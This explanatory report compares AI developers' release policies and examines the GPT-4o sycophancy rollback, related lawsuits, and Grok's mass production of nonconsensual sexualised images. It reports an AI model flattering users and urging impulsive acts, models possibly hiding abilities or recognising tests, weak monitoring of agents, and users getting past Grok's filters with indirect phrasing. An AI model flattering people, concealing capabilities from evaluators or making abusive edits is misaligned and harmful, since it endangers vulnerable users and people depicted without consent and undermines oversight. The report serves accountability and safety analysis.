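OpenAI counts its ability to fix some problems after release as evidence for releasing a model. It can argue that monitoring will catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, and one measure it suggests is how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. This is reasonable for attacks that take many attempts. But if one user could get what they need in a single conversation, even a quick patch may come too late, and OpenAI has to justify release by showing that the model refuses such requests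 or by limiting who has access.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

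The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This argument is most convincing when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can take those back. A rival might soon patch or withdraw a hosted model, and then OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add risk of their own. The conditions stop OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than its rival, but the minimum still depends on what the least careful developer does.

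In ordinary decisions too, OpenAI's advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't promise a separate announcement when that baseline changes the decision.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but a model reached that level first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised that the new framework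 would combine safeguards for training and release. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December.

### Anthropic's duty to pause, and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model became capable enough for the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

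Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company's October 2024 plan for meeting it, listed in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring for misuse, and rapid repair when someone finds a jailbreak. The first two have to work at launch, and the last helps only after a failure.

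Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. The system card, the safety report published with the model, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 but could not rule it out, so it turned on the safeguards as a precaution.

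This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result. It put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, whereas Brundage thought OpenAI was doing the opposite. It was also practical, since Anthropic later described the demands on its operations as reasonable.

But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. ASL-3 already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider a state had compromised. It called the revision minor and recorded it publicly. Still, a release requirement constrains a company much less if the company can narrow it a week before it applies.

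### Why Anthropic gave up the duty

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer obliges Anthropic to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

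Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. But it was hard to persuade them with an uncertain finding, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also seemed impossible for one company to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

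Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report explains what the company's models can do, how they might cause catastrophe and what safeguards exist to prevent it.

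Later revisions mostly concern review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Anthropic also clarified that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require a pause. The six-week delay it announced in November shows that it sometimes will, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy what would require it to pause.

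The roadmap is a weaker constraint than a release requirement. One of its first goals was to start ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic reported meeting it about five weeks later. Starting a project does not make a model safer to release, though Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

The change was a main complaint in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. Signers included safety researchers, people who want faster AI development, the computer scientist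 Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The number of signatures is good evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show whether the old rule made releases safer. Better evidence for the critics comes from Anthropic, which says the old policy pushed it to build more accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. If the duty had that effect, giving it up loses a benefit even if the duty never stopped a launch. Anthropic replies that the roadmap will create the same pressure, but there is too little experience with the roadmap to know.

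### What the Risk Reports have revealed

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models, a distinction that release decisions need. It also gives reasons the assessment could be wrong. For example, the models might be better at hiding their abilities or recognising tests than Anthropic believes.

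*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for dangerous misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also changed its earlier assessment for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Classifiers of this kind were central to the ASL-3 safeguards. A company can therefore believe it meets a requirement at launch and still lack the protection for most of a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* listed other disclosures, including a case of unrestricted agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

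METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In the first, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models had been low in July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld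 from the public also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The argument that a model is safe to release because its abilities are limited gets weaker with every more capable model, so it is a worrying basis for the next release. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that it had also relied on its models' limitations until then, and that it would soon need safeguards it could depend on.

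The October review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for two assessments in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can't fully check this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

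METR's two reviews of the August report covered models that Anthropic already had in July. The reviews can improve the next decision, but they came too late to block the use of those models.

### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind has kept the older approach. Under version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, the kind of structured argument that European authorities require for automated vehicles. Google releases the model only after an internal body finds the case adequate. The levels cover help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Google also recommends its safeguards to the rest of the industry, arguing that one company's protection achieves little if others don't match it.

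The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires a provider that signs its safety chapter to define in advance what level of systemic risk it would accept, with a margin for error. The provider may put the model on the market only if it then judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if its effects would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

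Each provider still sets its own criteria, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. But each must give the EU's AI Office a written justification that the office can question.

OpenAI responded in May with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) described it as an account of how the company's practices match California's and the EU's requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. The new document includes a step for deciding whether systemic risk is acceptable, and its risk tiers include harmful manipulation. The EU Code thus appears to have led OpenAI to bring back a subject close to the one it had dropped a year earlier.

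| Text | What it requires before release | What it leaves to later repair | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm from a High model; for a Critical model, already during development | New jailbreaks, through monitoring and patches | Persuasion, ordinary errors and any harm below the "severe" level |
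| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | ASL-3 safeguards once the company cannot rule out the need for them | New jailbreaks, through rapid response | Everyday harms; theft of weights by sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.3 | The safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of others, with no general duty to pause | Gaps between those safeguards and its advice to the industry, which it discloses in Risk Reports | Everyday harms |
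| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | A safety case that an internal body finds adequate | New threats, through updated safeguards | Everyday harms and ordinary errors |
| EU Code of Practice | The provider's own finding that systemic risk is acceptable | Serious incidents, which the provider must report and address | Risks that are not systemic |

### What regulators can enforce

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall order would achieve little with an open-weight model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign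 must show in some other way that it complies.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the documents they use to comply with the new transparency laws. Anthropic complies partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, much as OpenAI now has its governance framework. It is unclear how far a regulator could hold either company to its older voluntary policy. Employees can report suspected violations internally, but neither company has given an outsider the power to stop a launch.

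### Whether "sufficiently minimize" sets a bar

OpenAI never states how small its safeguards must make a risk to "sufficiently minimize" it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written soon after version 2 of the framework appeared, prefers the new structure to the old one and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the passages on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

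OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as strengthening the requirements behind the phrase. The update does add some substance by listing things OpenAI could measure, such as how much effort testers need to break a safeguard and how many harmful actions a monitor catches. The framework requires staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it publishes no thresholds and describes its examples as illustrative. Two members of the advisory group could therefore read the same report and disagree about launching, and neither could point to a rule the other had broken.

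Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard to check compliance against. A model may also have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer.

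The main argument against fixed requirements is that companies tried them early and got them wrong. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and a 2024 review found that one round had finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. The policy also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, which Anthropic could not reliably measure. The company extended the testing interval to six months and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Its later trouble with biological thresholds was more serious because, by then, whether a model had crossed a threshold affected which safeguards it needed.

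This is a good argument against fixing the safeguards for models several generations away, but a much weaker one for leaving out the pass mark for a safeguard that already exists. In the FDA's worked example, the agency fixes the success rate a device must show and varies how much uncertainty it will accept, so its standard is specific but still flexible. An AI developer could likewise announce, before the final tests, how many hours expert attackers must spend without finding a universal jailbreak. The first figure would probably be wrong, but the developer could change it for the next model, and outsiders would see the size of the change.

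## GPT-4o: a flattering update that passed its tests and was withdrawn within days

A published pass mark helps only if the tests check for the right fault. In April 2025, OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o through its usual review and released it in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy.

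OpenAI explained on 2 May how this had happened. Willison (2025), who had found the first explanation thin, compared the new one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The account is OpenAI's own, but the company admits enough mistakes to make it fairly credible.

### What OpenAI checked before launch

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
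| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch | Passed |
| Tests of hallucination (invented facts) and deception | The model's own misbehaviour | Mostly tracked progress | OpenAI gives none |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Estimated how useful the model would be | Generally good |
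| Hands-on testing | Whether experienced staff found the model helpful and respectful | Advice | Some testers felt that something was off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Evidence for or against launch | Users liked it |

For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI also checked capability thresholds and had people attack the model to look for new risks.

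OpenAI had designed the blocking tests mostly to check whether the model refused harmful requests. Sycophancy doesn't fit that pattern because the request itself can be harmless. When someone shows ChatGPT a bad business plan, the harm comes from an answer that is too encouraging.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance on the model but had not yet made that work part of its launch review.

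### How user ratings helped cause the fault

Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, which reinforces answers that score well on a set of reward signals. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

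An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest criticism of the business plan gets 8 from the main signal and 4 from the ratings signal, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the ratings signal has 20 percent, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training makes the model more flattering even though neither signal has changed.

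OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Another change involved memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it learned about a user in earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI tried the update on users in an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group and comparing the results with those of the old one. This small staged release missed a fault it should have exposed, because OpenAI measured users' approval, which it had just trained the model partly to win. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the model's answers were good for people. OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time.

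An average rating can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 10,000 people took part in such a trial for a week and the update was dangerous for 0.15 percent of them, only 15 people would be at risk. Their ratings would barely affect the average, and some of them might rate the harmful answers highly.

None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, but a few said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

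OpenAI used expert testers to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests were a poor reason to overrule the testers. The decision to release is still understandable, because a company that delayed every update over a vague doubt would release very little.

### The repair, day by day

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

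The withdrawal was much faster than Cruise's five weeks or the more than two years between the start of the Autopilot investigation and Tesla's recall. OpenAI could act quickly because it controlled every copy of the model and had an earlier version ready, and because the fault was conspicuous. A slightly less flattering update might have stayed in use for months, because users would have had less to complain about. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it, which made the fault harder to recognise.

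### Behaviour becomes a release requirement

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural faults, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch review, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

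The new rule corrects OpenAI's mistake in April, when it had a warning but no established practice of acting on it. The rule doesn't specify how strong a tester's doubt has to be, so a manager could still decide that "slightly off" was not enough, whereas a test with a pass mark would be harder to ignore.

On 27 October, almost six months after the rollback, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company was adding some of those tests, covering emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety testing for future models. Such testing is difficult partly because experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. When clinicians rated the model's responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related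 work* (2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

### What the rollback could not undo

The rollback changed later answers, but it could not undo what people had already done because of the flattering ones, such as leaving a job or cutting off a relative. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted on such answers. Most of them probably came to no harm, but the update was most dangerous for people already in distress, and ChatGPT has many such users.

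In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, the news site The Decoder calculated. OpenAI estimated that another 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap. If the rate for suicidal planning or intent was the same in April, about 750,000 people a week were having such conversations, some of them with the faulty model.

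These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, and they are uncertain. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably. For example, if 0.1 percent of users really had such conversations, a detection system might catch 90 percent of those users but wrongly flag 0.05 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 0.14 percent of all users, and more than a third of those flags would be false alarms. Even if OpenAI's estimate were three times too high, about 400,000 people a week would still be having these conversations.

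A patch can improve the answers such people receive. According to OpenAI, its October version of GPT-5 gave 65 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. But if a bad answer contributes to a death, a later version can't undo the death, so the share of bad answers at launch matters even when the developer can fix the model within days.

### The lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users concern GPT-4o's original launch on 13 May 2024, not the April update. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reported that most plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing the model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If they are right, the rollback returned users to a version that was also sycophantic, though less so.

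The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward so that it would come a day before a Google event, compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time.

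The Raines cite OpenAI's later report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm test that used single questions but 73.5 percent on one with several rounds of conversation. The tests may have differed in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that launch tests made up of single questions would have missed.

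The complaint also quotes Altman, who on the day Adam died defended iterative deployment as a way of getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". That is a poor description of the conversations in these lawsuits, though it may be fair for the average chatbot conversation. OpenAI had users having both kinds of conversation from the first day.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

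In February 2026, a California judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), concerns how the courts will handle the cases and does not rule on the allegations. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that it was still unsettled whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They allege that it tested models too little before release, and describe sycophancy as a way of manipulating users into depending on ChatGPT. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life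 to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's accusation of "irreparable harm", including deaths.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and will keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect". The incidents in the states' suits may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Later protections may reduce future harm, but they don't resolve the states' claim that OpenAI misled people about the earlier product.

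### Users who wanted the model back

OpenAI could withdraw the April update easily because people had used it for only a few days. But GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

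*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found two main reasons for the protest: people had built the model into their work, and many had become attached to it as a companion. Some felt grief and betrayal when it disappeared, and having no choice made them angrier. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that users also debated how much notice OpenAI had given and whether the replacement was ready.

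*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The warning is particularly persuasive for sycophancy, because users enjoy the behaviour that the developer wants to remove. User approval had misled OpenAI before the April launch, and four months later it made an older model hard to retire. But some users had practical reasons to object, and withdrawal has its own risks, as it did with the Fidelis heart lead, because suddenly losing a companion can hurt people.

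OpenAI found a partial solution that kept GPT-4o available. By October 2025, it was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Its clinicians had found that the new GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Business customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, although with more than 900 million weekly users that could still be several hundred thousand people. The delay gave them time to adjust, but it also meant that a model OpenAI's own experts had rated worse stayed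 in use for another six months.

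## Grok's image editing: a foreseeable harm repaired only after launch

OpenAI had no launch test for GPT-4o's flattery, which was hard to recognise in any single answer. The harm from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was much easier to foresee. In December 2025, xAI gave Grok a new image editing feature on the social network X, and users asked it to undress people in photographs. Journalists had already reported the same abuse in May.

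### An old fault in a new feature

Grok has a public account on X. Users can reply to someone's post with a request to Grok, and it answers publicly in the same thread. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported that users were replying to women's photos with "remove her clothes" and that Grok was posting pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. Grok refused requests for full nudity, so it had a safeguard, but a narrow one. After the report, Grok began refusing to make the bikini and lingerie pictures too, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, so someone at xAI presumably knew about the problem by then.

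On 29 December, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported. The feature was free, with daily limits. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Many showed real women, and some showed children, in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses. It is unclear why the repair made in May did not prevent this. It may have covered only certain phrases, or the new feature may have bypassed it.

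The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to identify and reduce the risks of its services. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

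Rival products already blocked the obvious requests. In January, Reuters reporters tried nearly identical prompts on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested several kinds of harmful edit and found that Gemini still allowed about 13 percent of the unsafe requests and OpenAI's system about 18 percent. But xAI could have matched its rivals on the simplest cases. It had chosen to market Grok as less restricted, advertising a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems rejected, as Newcombe recalled in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*.

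### How many images Grok made

Three groups counted the images independently. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample and classified it with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures. AI Forensics reports the third count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

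| Who counted | What they examined | What they found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41 percent probably sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, sampled from 4.6 million | 65 percent sexualised; 0.5 percent sexualised and probably showing children | 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children |
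| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53 percent included people in minimal clothing; 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger, whether or not sexualised | None |

The first two totals differ partly because The New York Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative count, while CCDH counted everyone and treated any swimwear as sexualised. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out, CCDH also ignored the users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of invented ones. Nobody knows how many people Grok depicted without their consent.

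The figure of 23,000 for children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and guessing ages from pictures adds more uncertainty. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, a stronger claim than CCDH's broad definition supports.

All three counts cover only what Grok posted publicly. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse imagery online, found that people had also used the separate Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

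### Repairs in January and what still worked

X made its first repair on 8 or 9 January, when it limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. But Futurism noted that subscribers could still digitally undress people, and the separate app still generated images for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

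On 14 January, X began blocking requests to Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still made sexual images in private.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok more systematically, using fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases the reporters warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, a drop from 82 to 67 percent that could be chance with so few prompts.

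In June, a WIRED investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's own site, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that users had learned to describe a scene indirectly instead of asking for it outright. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it.

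A complete filter is hard to build, but xAI could have stopped the harm in the first week of January by switching the editing feature off within hours. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within three days of starting to release an update that made the chatbot flatter users, while X took about ten days to introduce a paywall. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge.

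### Harm to people who are not users

Withdrawing the feature would have stopped new images but not removed existing ones. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could open the image. Neither xAI nor X can delete copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere, or undo the harm to a woman whose colleagues have seen such a picture.

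Most of the people harmed had not asked Grok for anything. The woman in an altered photo had only posted a picture, or someone else had posted one of her. She could not protect herself by reading Grok's warnings or switching to a safer chatbot. Among the earlier cases, her situation is most like that of the pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. A patient who gets a new heart lead, by contrast, agrees to the operation and hopes to benefit, and even a ChatGPT user who receives bad advice chose to use ChatGPT.

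This also weakens the usual ways of finding faults after launch. Someone who asks for a degrading picture and gets it is a satisfied user, so ratings and sales would make the feature look successful. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated record engagement, though he did not mention the images. Victims noticed because Grok posted the pictures under their photos. If someone makes the same picture in the private app, the victim may never learn of it, so complaints may have fallen more than the harm did after the January repairs.

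Releasing the feature to a few users first would have reduced the harm, since the number of images grew with use. But xAI had little left to learn from a release. The abuse was already public knowledge, and the Reuters test shows that a few people using photos of themselves could have found the fault in an afternoon. This was what Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning, since it didn't require a release.

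### Whether the users are responsible

X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Musk initially defended users' right to generate whatever they liked within the law, according to Social Media Today. The argument for holding users responsible has some force, because the user picks the victim and writes the request, and people with the necessary skill could already make such pictures in ordinary editing software. In Britain, users who create them can face prosecution.

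But the threat applied only to illegal content, and a picture of someone in a bikini may be humiliating without being illegal. Prosecutors act after the harm is done, and could not have kept up with millions of images in two weeks. The number of images also depended heavily on the company's decisions. It rose fourteenfold after X launched the feature and Musk promoted it, and dropped when X restricted it, although X's users had hardly changed.

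Grok also carried out the edits when reporters told it that the subject did not consent. A human photo editor who did that would share the blame with the customer. Users are responsible for what they requested, and xAI is responsible for releasing a tool that made the edits when other companies' tools refused.

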